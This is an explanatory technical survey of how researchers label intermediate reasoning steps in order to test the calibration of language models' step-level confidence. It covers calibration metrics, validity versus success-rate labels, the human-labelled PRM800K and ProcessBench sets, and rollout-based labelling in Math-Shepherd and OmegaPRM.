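# Ground-truth labels for judging calibration of step-level self-confidence

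## What calibrated confidence in a reasoning step means

Large language models usually solve mathematics problems and other multi-step problems by writing out intermediate steps before the answer. The model itself, or a second model that reads the steps, can also estimate how likely each step is to be correct. Software that runs the model can use these estimates to decide whether to let it continue, send it back a few steps or abandon the attempt. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the steps given 80% confidence are correct.

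Checking calibration requires both the model's confidence in each step and a ground-truth label recording whether the step was correct. Final answers are easy to label because they can be compared with an answer key, but the key doesn't cover intermediate steps. Researchers have found several substitutes for a step-level key, and these do not all measure the same thing.

### Steps

A step is one segment of a written solution, usually a paragraph, that gets one confidence and one label. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on cutting reasoning short to save computation, reports no agreed definition of where a step begins and ends. It describes four kinds of method, of which splitting at every paragraph break is the most common. The others are splitting at every sentence or even every token (one of the word fragments that models read and write), making the model write a special marker between its thoughts,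 and asking a language model to divide up the text. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line, which made the steps trivial to separate.

Splitting a solution at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it, because models tend to put blank lines before and after displayed equations. *StepWiser* (2025) describes this problem and addresses it by training the model to mark off segments that each make a complete logical move. The choice of where to split also matters for calibration. A fragment such as "Now multiply 12 by 5:" can hardly be wrong, so a solution full of such fragments will have a high share of correct steps however bad its mathematics is.

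### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence in a step is to ask for it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) has models end every step with two lines, "Step confidence: X%" and "On-track: Y%". The first is the model's confidence in that step alone, and the second is its confidence that every step so far is correct. A probability that the model writes out this way is a stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized" confidence. Getting one takes a single run of the model and no access to its internals.

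Researchers with access to a language model's token probabilities can also score a step by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) takes the mean of their logarithms. In mathematics, *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) averages a token-level score only over the tokens in mathematical expressions, on the ground that the symbols matter more to correctness than the words around them. These averages measure how expected the wording was, so a correct step with odd wording can score low and a wrong but fluent one can score high. A mean log-probability can rank steps, but it is never above zero, so researchers must convert it into a probability of correctness before they can judge its calibration.

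Asking a yes-or-no question avoids the conversion. *EpiCaR* (2026) asks the model whether its finished answer is correct, then divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to single steps, placing a plus or minus sign after each one and looking at the probability that a language model gives to either sign.

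The last kind of confidence comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues built one that predicts, after the last token of a step, whether the step is correct. They multiply the step scores to get a score for the solution, and use that to pick the best of many attempts. Strictly, this is one model's confidence in another model's work. Picking the best attempt doesn't require calibration, since only the order of the scores matters, as Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) observe in *Know What You Don't Know*. But anyone who reads a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct is making a claim that the usual measures of calibration can check.

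### Three measures

Write $c_i$ for the confidence in step $i$ and $y_i$ for its label, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it takes. A real data set may hold only a handful of steps with a confidence of exactly 0.83, so the standard measure puts steps of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

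$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of those with label 1, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

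Lower is better for both. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct step has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would give 0.5.

Suppose a model writes ten steps. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2. The two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the gaps, 0.15. The table compares these confidences with two alternatives for the same ten steps.

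| Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five steps, 0.6 for the other five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for the first five, 0.4 for the others | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, six of the ten steps are correct, so a model that writes 60% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a lower ECE than the model in the top row. But its confidence can't be used to find the errors, because correct and wrong steps get the same number. Park and colleagues call this predictor collapse, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC next to ECE because of it. Step-level work is especially vulnerable to this, because most steps in a typical solution may well be correct. If every solution has twenty steps and exactly one mistake, a model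 that writes 95% after each step has an ECE of zero but never flags a mistake.

The Brier score does reflect the difference, though only slightly here. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the score splits into three terms. For the top row, the base rate of correct steps contributes 0.24, which is the constant prediction's entire score. Miscalibration adds 0.025, and separating a group with 80% correct from a group with 40% correct subtracts 0.04, for a total of 0.225. The bottom row has the same separation and no miscalibration, but its Brier score is still 0.20, so a Brier score well above zero does not by itself mean poor calibration.

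AUROC has the opposite weakness from ECE because it depends only on the order of the confidences. It is the same in the top and bottom rows, and it would not change if a model divided every confidence by ten. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie. Overconfident and underconfident steps in the same bin cancel out.

### Two meanings of "correct"

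All of these formulas take the label $y_i$ as given. Lin and colleagues note that their definition of step-level calibration works for any fixed choice of label, but that the choice determines which real-world quantity the result describes. Reasoning steps have two main candidate labels, and simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

A problem asks for 12 × 15. The solution splits this into 12 × 10 and 12 × 5, correctly writes 12 × 10 = 120, and then incorrectly writes 12 × 5 = 50. If a model continues from there many times, some continuations add 120 and 50 to get 170, while others correct the 50 to 60 and get 180. If four in ten make that correction, the solution still has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer after a false step.

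A step is valid if it is correct given the problem and the steps before it. The step 12 × 5 = 50 is invalid regardless of the steps that follow. The success rate is the probability that a given model reaches the right final answer from a given partial solution, which is 0.4 here. A rollout is one sampled continuation to a final answer, and the completer is the model that generates it.

A valid step can also have a low measured success rate. For example, an Olympiad problem asks for all positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ that satisfy an equation in which the three play identical roles. The solution begins by assuming that $a \le b \le c$, which is valid because of the symmetry. If the completer then tries a hundred times to finish the solution and fails every time, the step's measured success rate is zero. A stronger completer might finish half the time, which would give the same step a success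 rate of about 0.5.

If a model reported 40% confidence after many steps like 12 × 5 = 50, it would be well calibrated about success but badly overconfident about validity. A confidence of 95% after steps like the Olympiad opening would be about right for validity but far too high for success. Uncertainty also means something different for each quantity. A step is either valid or invalid once it is written, so 70% confidence in its validity reflects incomplete knowledge of a fixed fact. A success rate is itself a probability, so even someone who knew everything about the completer would still put the chance of success after 12 × 5 = 50 at 40%.

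The literature has several names for this split. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, use "reward labels" for whether the step is correct and "value labels" for the chance of future success. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve "process reward model" for a model that judges the current step and call one that predicts future success a value model. Usage varies, however. Gadetsky and colleagues define a process reward model's score as the probability that a step is correct, and add in a footnote that other papers mean the chance of an eventual right answer. One such paper, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), defines the quality of a step as the probability of a correct final answer given everything up to that step. Theron's on-track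 figure measures the validity of the steps already written, although it sounds like a forecast.

Both quantities have problems. Validity becomes ambiguous after the first error, the earliest invalid step in a solution. If the solution continues with 120 + 50 = 170, the addition is correct and follows from the lines above, but 170 is not 12 × 15. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding steps, and treats later steps as inheriting the error. Each label therefore applies to the solution up to that step rather than to the step alone, and once one label is "wrong", all later labels are too. *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether models can find mistakes in solutions, avoids this question by requiring models to identify only the first error.

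Validity is even harder to define in long tasks carried out by agents, which are models that work through a series of actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that several different actions may be acceptable at any point, so "the correct step" has no clear meaning, and it uses eventual success as the target instead. That is reasonable for an agent, but it has the same weakness as in the Olympiad case, because the success rate depends on both the text and the completer. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how this makes the success rate a misleading measure of validity, since a weak completer can fail from a sound partial solution and a strong one can repair a mistake.

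Multiplying the confidences of all the steps is not a valid way to get from one quantity to the other, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a solution has two steps, and a single fair coin decides whether both are correct or both are wrong. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is calibrated, and the product is 0.25, but the chance that both steps are correct is 0.5. If the second step is instead correct only when the first is wrong, the product is still 0.25, but the chance that both are correct is zero. Multiplying also assumes that errors are never repaired, but the continuations that reach 180 do repair an error.

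What a confidence should predict depends partly on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidence given before any reasoning should predict how often the model solves the problem, while confidence given after the answer should predict whether that particular answer is right. The model gives a step confidence between those two moments, when only part of the solution exists to be judged. Both targets therefore seem natural, and the prompt has to specify which one the model should predict.

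### Four sources of labels

People can read a solution and label its steps, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did when they marked steps positive, negative or neutral. Rollouts produce a label by counting how many continuations from the step reach the known answer, or by checking whether any do. A judge model is another language model that reads the problem and the solution, sometimes with a reference solution, and labels the steps. Labels based on the final outcome take the least work to produce, because every step gets the same label as the solution's final answer.

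People and judge models try to judge whether a step is valid, while rollouts estimate the success rate from that step. A final outcome amounts to one rollout from each step, using the continuation that the model wrote.

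## Human labels: PRM800K and ProcessBench

PRM800K and *ProcessBench* are the standard sets of human labels for step validity in mathematics. Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K in 2023, mainly to train process reward models, and the Qwen team at Alibaba released *ProcessBench* in December 2024 as a test set. For both, people read solutions written by language models and marked where the solutions went wrong. The two teams chose their solutions differently and had different rules for what counts as wrong, which affects any calibration score that uses the labels.

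### PRM800K

The problems in PRM800K come from MATH, a public set of competition problems with short, checkable answers. A single fine-tuned version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Lightman and colleagues credit the labels to a team at the data-labelling company Scale and to many individual labellers. The labellers saw each problem's final answer, which could clear up a misunderstanding, but no reference solution, which might have biased them towards one route to the answer.

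Labellers rated steps positive, neutral or negative. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any calculation in it is easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative, including a correct calculation that is hard to check. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar rule, under which a step is bad if checking it takes extensive effort. A model that is rightly 95% confident that a hard-to-check calculation is valid would therefore look overconfident.

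Anyone using PRM800K has to decide whether neutral steps count as correct. For example, one solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 starts with a restatement of the goal, a plan to factor both numbers, and an incorrect factorisation of 200,000. The labeller rated these three steps neutral, neutral and negative, so two of them are correct if neutral counts as correct, and none are otherwise. Lightman and colleagues got their best results in picking solutions when they counted neutral as positive, and the Qwen team also counted it as positive when training a model on PRM800K. Counting neutral as correct is also the natural choice for a test of validity, because a neutral step is correct by definition.

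The labelling had two phases. In phase 1, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers rated several alternatives for each step. The solution then continued from an acceptable alternative, and if there were none, the labeller could write a step. This was cumbersome and repetitive, so in phase 2 the labellers read complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. In phase 1, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly but only 58.6% of the steps were correct, presumably because labellers also rated alternatives that the solution didn't follow. In phase 2, only 13.2% of solutions ended correctly but 74.1% of the steps were correct, since a wrong solution can have many correct steps before its first mistake.

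The researchers deliberately kept right answers rare in phase 2. In each of ten rounds, they scored many solutions to each problem with their current process reward model and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with a wrong final answer. These solutions are good training data because the model must be mistaken about at least one step in each. But they are a poor test of calibration, because selecting high-scoring solutions with known errors all but guarantees that the model, and any other that makes similar mistakes, will look overconfident.

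For quality control, the researchers marked the wrong steps in some solutions themselves. Each phase 2 labeller first had to label 30 of these solutions, and only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time could continue. The researchers also hid checks among the ordinary work and removed labellers whose quality slipped. The full release holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding the quality-control items and the tasks that labellers could not finish leaves about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The 75% admission threshold does not measure how accurate the finished labels are, and each record holds only one labeller's ratings.

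### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* has only 3,400 solutions, but at least three experts read each one. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families wrote the solutions. Some models start a new paragraph after every equation and others rarely do, so the Qwen team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct redo the paragraph breaks to make each paragraph a complete logical step. It altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team removed any whose final answer changed.

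ProcessBench's annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination. They looked for the earliest error, which could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or a missing justification that affects the solution's validity. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. These make errors easier to find, but they also bring back the risk that an unusual but valid approach looks wrong, which Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid.

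Three experts first read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it, until three agreed. The team discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. It also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the experts found no error. These were under 1% of cases, mostly at Olympiad level, and in each one either the experts had missed a mistake or the answer key was wrong. In all, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions.

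| Problems | First three experts agreed, erroneous solutions | First three experts agreed, correct solutions | Right final answers with an invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

On Omni-MATH, more than half of the solutions that reach the right answer contain an invalid step, and a label copied from the final answer would mark that step correct. These rates are probably too low, because solutions that experts disagreed on were discarded, and experts disagree more often about solutions that contain an error.

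The rates also depend on how strict the annotators are about missing justification. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), physicists labeled solutions to hard physics questions under rules that don't count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, gives no credit to a claim without enough support. It covers 1,860 steps that leading models of 2025 wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems. A step that calls a function "clearly increasing" could be labeled valid under the first set of rules and invalid under the second, so a model's confidence in such steps can't be calibrated to both.

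### How far annotators agree

Part of the gap between erroneous and correct solutions comes from the form of the task. Experts who find no error all give the same answer, but those who find one count as disagreeing if they place it even one step apart. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step was allowed. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for one model on *ProcessBench*. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched the human verdict on whether there was an error for 96% of solutions, and the exact location for 85%.

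Disagreement about where an error occurs can distort measurements of step-level calibration. Suppose the mistake is in step 4 but the annotators settle on step 5. A model whose confidence drops to 30% at step 4 will look underconfident there, because the step is labeled correct. If its confidence returns to 90% at step 5 because that step is fine in itself, it will look overconfident there, because the step is labeled wrong.

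The agreement figures in the table cover only the solutions that the Qwen team kept. Across the four subsets, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of those. Including the discarded 30%, they agreed on a little under half of all the solutions they read.

*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement outside mathematics. Three annotators, typically with bachelor's degrees, read each of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, written by fifteen models. The share of solutions on which all three agreed ranged from 72.0% for problems that mix kinds of logical reasoning to 92.1% for inductive reasoning. The average across the nine subject areas is about 81%, although the paper gives a total of 76.4%. Only about 15% of solutions were dropped.

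These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from *ProcessBench*. When Sun and colleagues' annotators disagreed, they read each other's verdicts and reasons and could change their own verdicts, for up to two rounds. The agreement figures appear to have been measured after this discussion, whereas *ProcessBench* reports agreement among the first three readings. The higher agreement may therefore reflect discussion rather than easier material or better labels. Even after discussion, annotators agreed less often on erroneous solutions than on correct ones. In physics, all three agreed on 79.9% of the erroneous solutions and 93.4% of the correct ones.

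Agreement is also not the same as accuracy, since three experts can make the same mistake. No independent audit of the labels in PRM800K or *ProcessBench* appears to exist. The Qwen team acknowledges that some of its error locations may be wrong, particularly for Olympiad-level problems. Even a few wrong labels matter at the top of the confidence scale. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, steps with a true accuracy of $p$ will have a measured accuracy of

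$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon = p + \varepsilon(1-2p).$$

If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that is right on 95% of the steps to which it assigns 95% confidence will appear to be right on only 90.5% of them, so the label errors alone make it look overconfident by 4.5 points. At 50% confidence, the errors cancel out.

### Steps after the first error

Marking only the first error predates PRM800K. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first step with a major mistake. They then labelled every earlier step correct, and that step and every later one incorrect. Lightman and colleagues instead left the later steps unlabelled, to make a fair comparison between training on step labels and training on final answers. Both methods show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and step labels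 up to the first error add only its location. Labelling later steps would have given step-level training a further advantage, and leaving them out also kept the labelling cost down.

The first-error convention helps in judging calibration because the same labels can test both figures Theron's prompt elicits, the confidence in a single step and the on-track percentage. Up to and including the first error, "this step is valid" and "every step so far is valid" have the same label. After the first error, a step can be valid even though not every step so far is, and neither statement has a label.

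The problem about 20! and 200,000 shows how much this leaves open. Its solution has sixteen steps, and the error is in the third, which gives 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$ when it is really $2^6 \cdot 5^5$. The next eleven steps factor 20! correctly and state the rule for finding a common factor. They don't use the false factorisation at all. Only the last two steps do, and they arrive at 320,000 instead of 40,000. The share of correct steps depends on the rule for the steps after the error:

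| Rule | Example | Steps with a label | Correct steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | *ProcessBench* | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Mark every later step wrong | Uesato and colleagues | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Mark a later step wrong if it has an error or builds on one | Pandit and colleagues | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| Mark a later step wrong only if it adds a new error | Exam marking with "error carried forward" | 16 | 15 | 94% |

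A model that reported 90% confidence after every step would be overconfident by 23, 78 or 9 points under the first three rules, and slightly underconfident under the last. A calibration result for whole solutions is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state their rule. First-error labels don't require this choice, but they can't be used to check whether a model's confidence falls after a mistake and stays low, which is information a system would need to decide when to go back.

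None of these rules deals well with models that correct themselves. If step 9 repairs a mistake in step 3, step 9 has no label under the first rule and is wrong under the second. The instructions in *VersaPRM* allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an abandoned approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way. When their annotators discussed the pilot, they disagreed most about how to treat such exploration.

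### Calibration on a selected set of solutions

ProcessBench leaves out solutions on which five experts could not agree, so many of the hardest cases are missing. A well-calibrated model should often be unsure about these cases, but its measured calibration is the same whether it would give them 60% or 95% confidence.

The balance between right and wrong final answers has a larger effect. ProcessBench includes 200 solutions of each kind for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three collections. Suppose that a model normally solves 90% of its problems, and that the solutions it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Balancing the test set raises the share of wrong solutions from 10% to 50% and lowers the share of right ones from 90% to 50%, so each wrong solution counts nine times as much relative to a right one. The solutions with 90% confidence, which had nine right ones for every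 wrong one, now have equal numbers of each. Their measured accuracy falls to 50%, although the model hasn't changed. AUROC would stay the same, because it compares right solutions with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each.

The distortion is smaller for single steps because wrong solutions also contain valid steps. In *ProcessBench*, the 1,179 fully correct solutions contain about 8,150 steps, and the remaining solutions contain 2,221 first errors. Counting only these steps, more than 78% are correct, and including the valid steps before each error raises that share. Researchers can reweight the results if they know how often a model reaches the right answer in ordinary use. Without this reweighting, an ECE from the balanced set is a poor guide to the model's calibration elsewhere.

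Another limitation is that the steps come from a fixed group of twelve models, so asking a newer model for its confidence in a step tests how well it judges another model's work. Only the original twelve could rate their own steps, and even the largest contributor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote only 526 of the 3,400 solutions. These models would also be rating finished text with redrawn paragraph breaks, rather than giving a confidence as they write. Wu and colleagues add that the twelve models don't reason at length before answering, and that they make more elementary mistakes than newer models that do.

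Testing a current model's confidence in its own steps against human labels therefore requires labelling new solutions, which takes a lot of time and money. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours to label 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. Sun and colleagues had three annotators label each solution, and each annotator took about ten minutes and was paid two dollars per solution.

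## Labels from sampled continuations: Math-Shepherd

Expert labels for hard problems can take many minutes per step. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the expert with a language model and an answer key. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, an idea taken from tree search in game-playing programs. It estimates that potential by having the model finish the solution from that step several times and checking each final answer against the key. Many later data sets use the same method.

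### How the labelling works

To label step $i$, a program deletes everything after it, which leaves the problem and the first $i$ steps. The completer continues from there $N$ times, with random sampling so that the continuations differ, and each rollout ends in an answer $a_j$. The program then compares these answers with the known answer $a^*$. The hard rollout label is

$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

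and the soft rollout label is the fraction of rollouts that succeed:

$$y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

If the completer continues eight times from the false step 12 × 5 = 50, and three of the rollouts correct the mistake and reach 180, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The Olympiad opening from which every rollout fails gets 0 for both labels. Only the final answers are checked, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also counts as a success.

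Math-Shepherd applied this to solutions from two small models, taking 15 per problem from each and removing duplicates. The completer, LLemma-7B, has 7 billion parameters and wrote eight rollouts from each step. The resulting dataset covers about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd trained its process reward model on the hard labels, mainly for convenience, because ordinary language-model training can handle a choice between two tokens. The tokens stood for "has potential" and "no potential", which describe the labels better than "correct" and "incorrect".

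There is also a principled argument for the hard label. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that in logical reasoning, a partial solution should count as correct if any rollout from it reaches the right answer. This would be sound if completers always built on the steps they were given, but they can also correct a false step, ignore it or guess the answer.

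### The check against human labels

Math-Shepherd compares its hard labels with manual labels for 160 steps from the GSM8K training set. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and $N = 4$, the hard labels agreed with the manual labels on 86% of the steps. A 13B completer reached 85.0% with the same $N$. Older automatic methods, which compare each step with reference solutions, reached between 61.3% and 75.6%.

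A sample of 160 steps gives a 95% margin of error of about five points, so the two completers are indistinguishable. Accuracy also depends on what share of the steps were valid. If 80% were valid, a program that called every step valid would score 80%.

The conditions were also favourable, because GSM8K problems are easy and the completer had already seen the questions in an augmented version of the GSM8K training set. When the team trained a completer without the questions behind the 160 steps, its labels matched the human ones markedly less well. They concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance. But this could make the labels less reliable for testing whether a step is valid, because a completer that remembers an answer can also reach it after an invalid step. The 86% also doesn't directly describe the training labels, which came from a 7B completer with $N = 8$.

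Later checks on harder problems found lower accuracy. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found accuracies of 61% to 67%.

Math-Shepherd also varied $N$. The hard labels became less accurate when $N$ rose above 4, which the paper attributes to false positives. The soft labels moved closer to the human labels as $N$ grew, as measured by cross-entropy, which penalizes low probability on the true label. In discussing its limitations, the paper says that label quality rises with $N$, but its results support this only for soft labels.

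### Why more rollouts can make hard labels worse

Let $q$ be the success rate from a partial solution. If the rollouts are independent, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-q)^N$, so

$$\Pr(y^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-q)^N.$$

| Success rate $q$ | $N = 4$ | $N = 8$ | $N = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

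The formula depends only on $q$ and $N$, not on whether the step is valid. A valid first step in a hard problem and an incorrect step in an easier one can both have $q = 0.1$, so they are equally likely to get a positive label. As $N$ grows, the probability of a positive label approaches 1 for every step from which the completer has any chance of succeeding.

The effect of a larger $N$ therefore depends on the problems. Suppose that 80% of steps are valid with $q = 0.8$, and the rest are invalid with $q = 0.1$. Nearly all the valid steps are already labeled positive at $N = 4$, so further rollouts mostly cause invalid steps to be labeled positive too, and the accuracy of the hard labels falls from 93% at $N = 4$ to 84% at $N = 16$. This would explain the decline on GSM8K. If the problems are so hard that valid steps have $q = 0.1$ and invalid ones $q = 0.01$, the same increase in $N$ raises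 accuracy from 47% to 82%.

The same formula distorts measured calibration. A model that correctly reported 10% wherever $q = 0.1$ would look underconfident by 47 percentage points against hard labels with $N = 8$ and by 71 with $N = 16$.

VisualPRM400K, a public set of 3.17 million steps from problems with images, labelled with $N = 16$, shows the size of the gap in practice. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average soft label is 0.857, but only 3.57% of the steps have a hard label of 0. A model that gave every step 96% confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated against the hard labels and about 10 points overconfident against the soft ones, although both come from the same rollouts.

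Li and colleagues also calculate how much a positive label reveals about $q$. They start with a Beta distribution for $q$, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by the parameters $a$ and $b$. After $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+N-k)$. A step with one success in 16 rollouts and a step with eight both get a hard label of 1. But if all values of $q$ are equally likely beforehand ($a = b = 1$), the chance that the true success rate is below 0.2 is 88% for the first step and under 0.3% for the second.

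Li and colleagues found that requiring more successful continuations for a positive label did not help. They trained process reward models on different versions of the labels and tested them against human step labels, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms. For one of their two base models, the score was 65.1 with ordinary hard labels, 64.3 when a positive label required two successes, and 63.0 when it required three. Their explanation is that some valid steps in hard problems have few successes, so a stricter rule marks them as wrong.

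Soft labels did worse still, at 61.5. Luo and colleagues found the opposite, with 70.1% accuracy from soft labels and 63.3% from hard ones, and Math-Shepherd reported no substantial difference. These comparisons measure which label trains a better reward model, so they don't settle which one to use in a calibration test. If the confidence is meant to predict the success rate, the soft label is the right choice, because its average over repeated sampling is $q$.

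### Sampling error in soft labels

Any single soft label can still be far from $q$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}},$$

which is 0.18 for $q = 0.5$ and $N = 8$. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts, and getting it down to 0.05 would take 100 per step.

A step can also be labelled zero even though the completer would sometimes succeed from it. *REIN* (2026), which deals with whole questions rather than steps, gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of $1 - 0.05^{1/N}$ on the success rate after $N$ failures in a row. After eight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 31%. The bound falls to about 17% after 16 failures and 4.6% after 64.

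How often this matters depends on how many steps have a low but non-zero success rate. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) reports how often extra attempts produced a first success on whole questions from four benchmarks. Of the questions with no success in eight attempts, 19.31% had one by the sixteenth. Only 0.43% of the questions still without a success had one between 16 and 24 attempts, and none did between 24 and 32. So for that model and those questions, 16 attempts were nearly as good as 32, but eight were not.

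Sampling error affects the measures of calibration differently. ECE compares averages over bins, and the errors in soft labels mostly cancel out when a bin holds many steps. They don't cancel in the Brier score, because it squares the difference for each step. For a step with confidence $c$, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(c - y^{\text{soft}})^2\right] = (c-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N}.$$

With $N = 8$, a model that outputs $q = 0.5$ exactly still scores 0.031, so Brier scores from data sets with different $N$ aren't comparable. AUROC needs labels of 0 or 1, so researchers must either threshold the soft labels or treat each rollout as a separate label.

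For single steps, the noise can hide large errors. Suppose a model is 80% confident of success from a step, and four of eight rollouts succeed. The model appears overconfident by 30 points, but four or fewer successes would occur about 6% of the time even if the true rate were 80%.

### The choice of completer

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but the success rate still depends on the completer. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes this explicit by writing the rate as $q^\pi$, where $\pi$ is the model that continues the solution. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on hard labels. They fine-tuned a Qwen model and a LLaMA model of similar size on the same data and had both label the steps of 1,000 solutions. The two models gave the same label to only 79% of the steps, and they agreed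 less often on longer solutions.

Some of that disagreement must be sampling error. With $q = 0.1$ and $N = 8$, one completer run twice would give different hard labels 49% of the time. Running each completer twice and comparing its labels would show how much of the remaining 21% comes from the models.

### Finding the first error by binary search

Math-Shepherd runs $N$ rollouts from every step. OmegaPRM, a method from Luo and colleagues at Google, reduces this computation by looking only for the first error. It starts with a solution that has a wrong final answer and runs $k$ rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, the method treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving the section it searches until a single step remains.

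In the paper's example, the method tests a solution after steps 4, 6 and 7. The success rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so it places the error in step 7. For a solution with $M$ steps, the number of rollouts grows with $k \log M$ instead of $kM$. Luo and colleagues used $k = 8$, so a 16-step solution takes 32 rollouts instead of 128.

The search assumes that there are no false positives or negatives, and it can't recover from either. Suppose an eight-step solution has its first error in step 3, and the completer still succeeds 10% of the time after step 4. The test at the midpoint has a 0.57 probability of coming out positive. If it does, the method searches steps 5 to 8, which don't contain the first error, and labels steps 3 and 4 correct. Luo and colleagues reduced this noise by leaving out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model.

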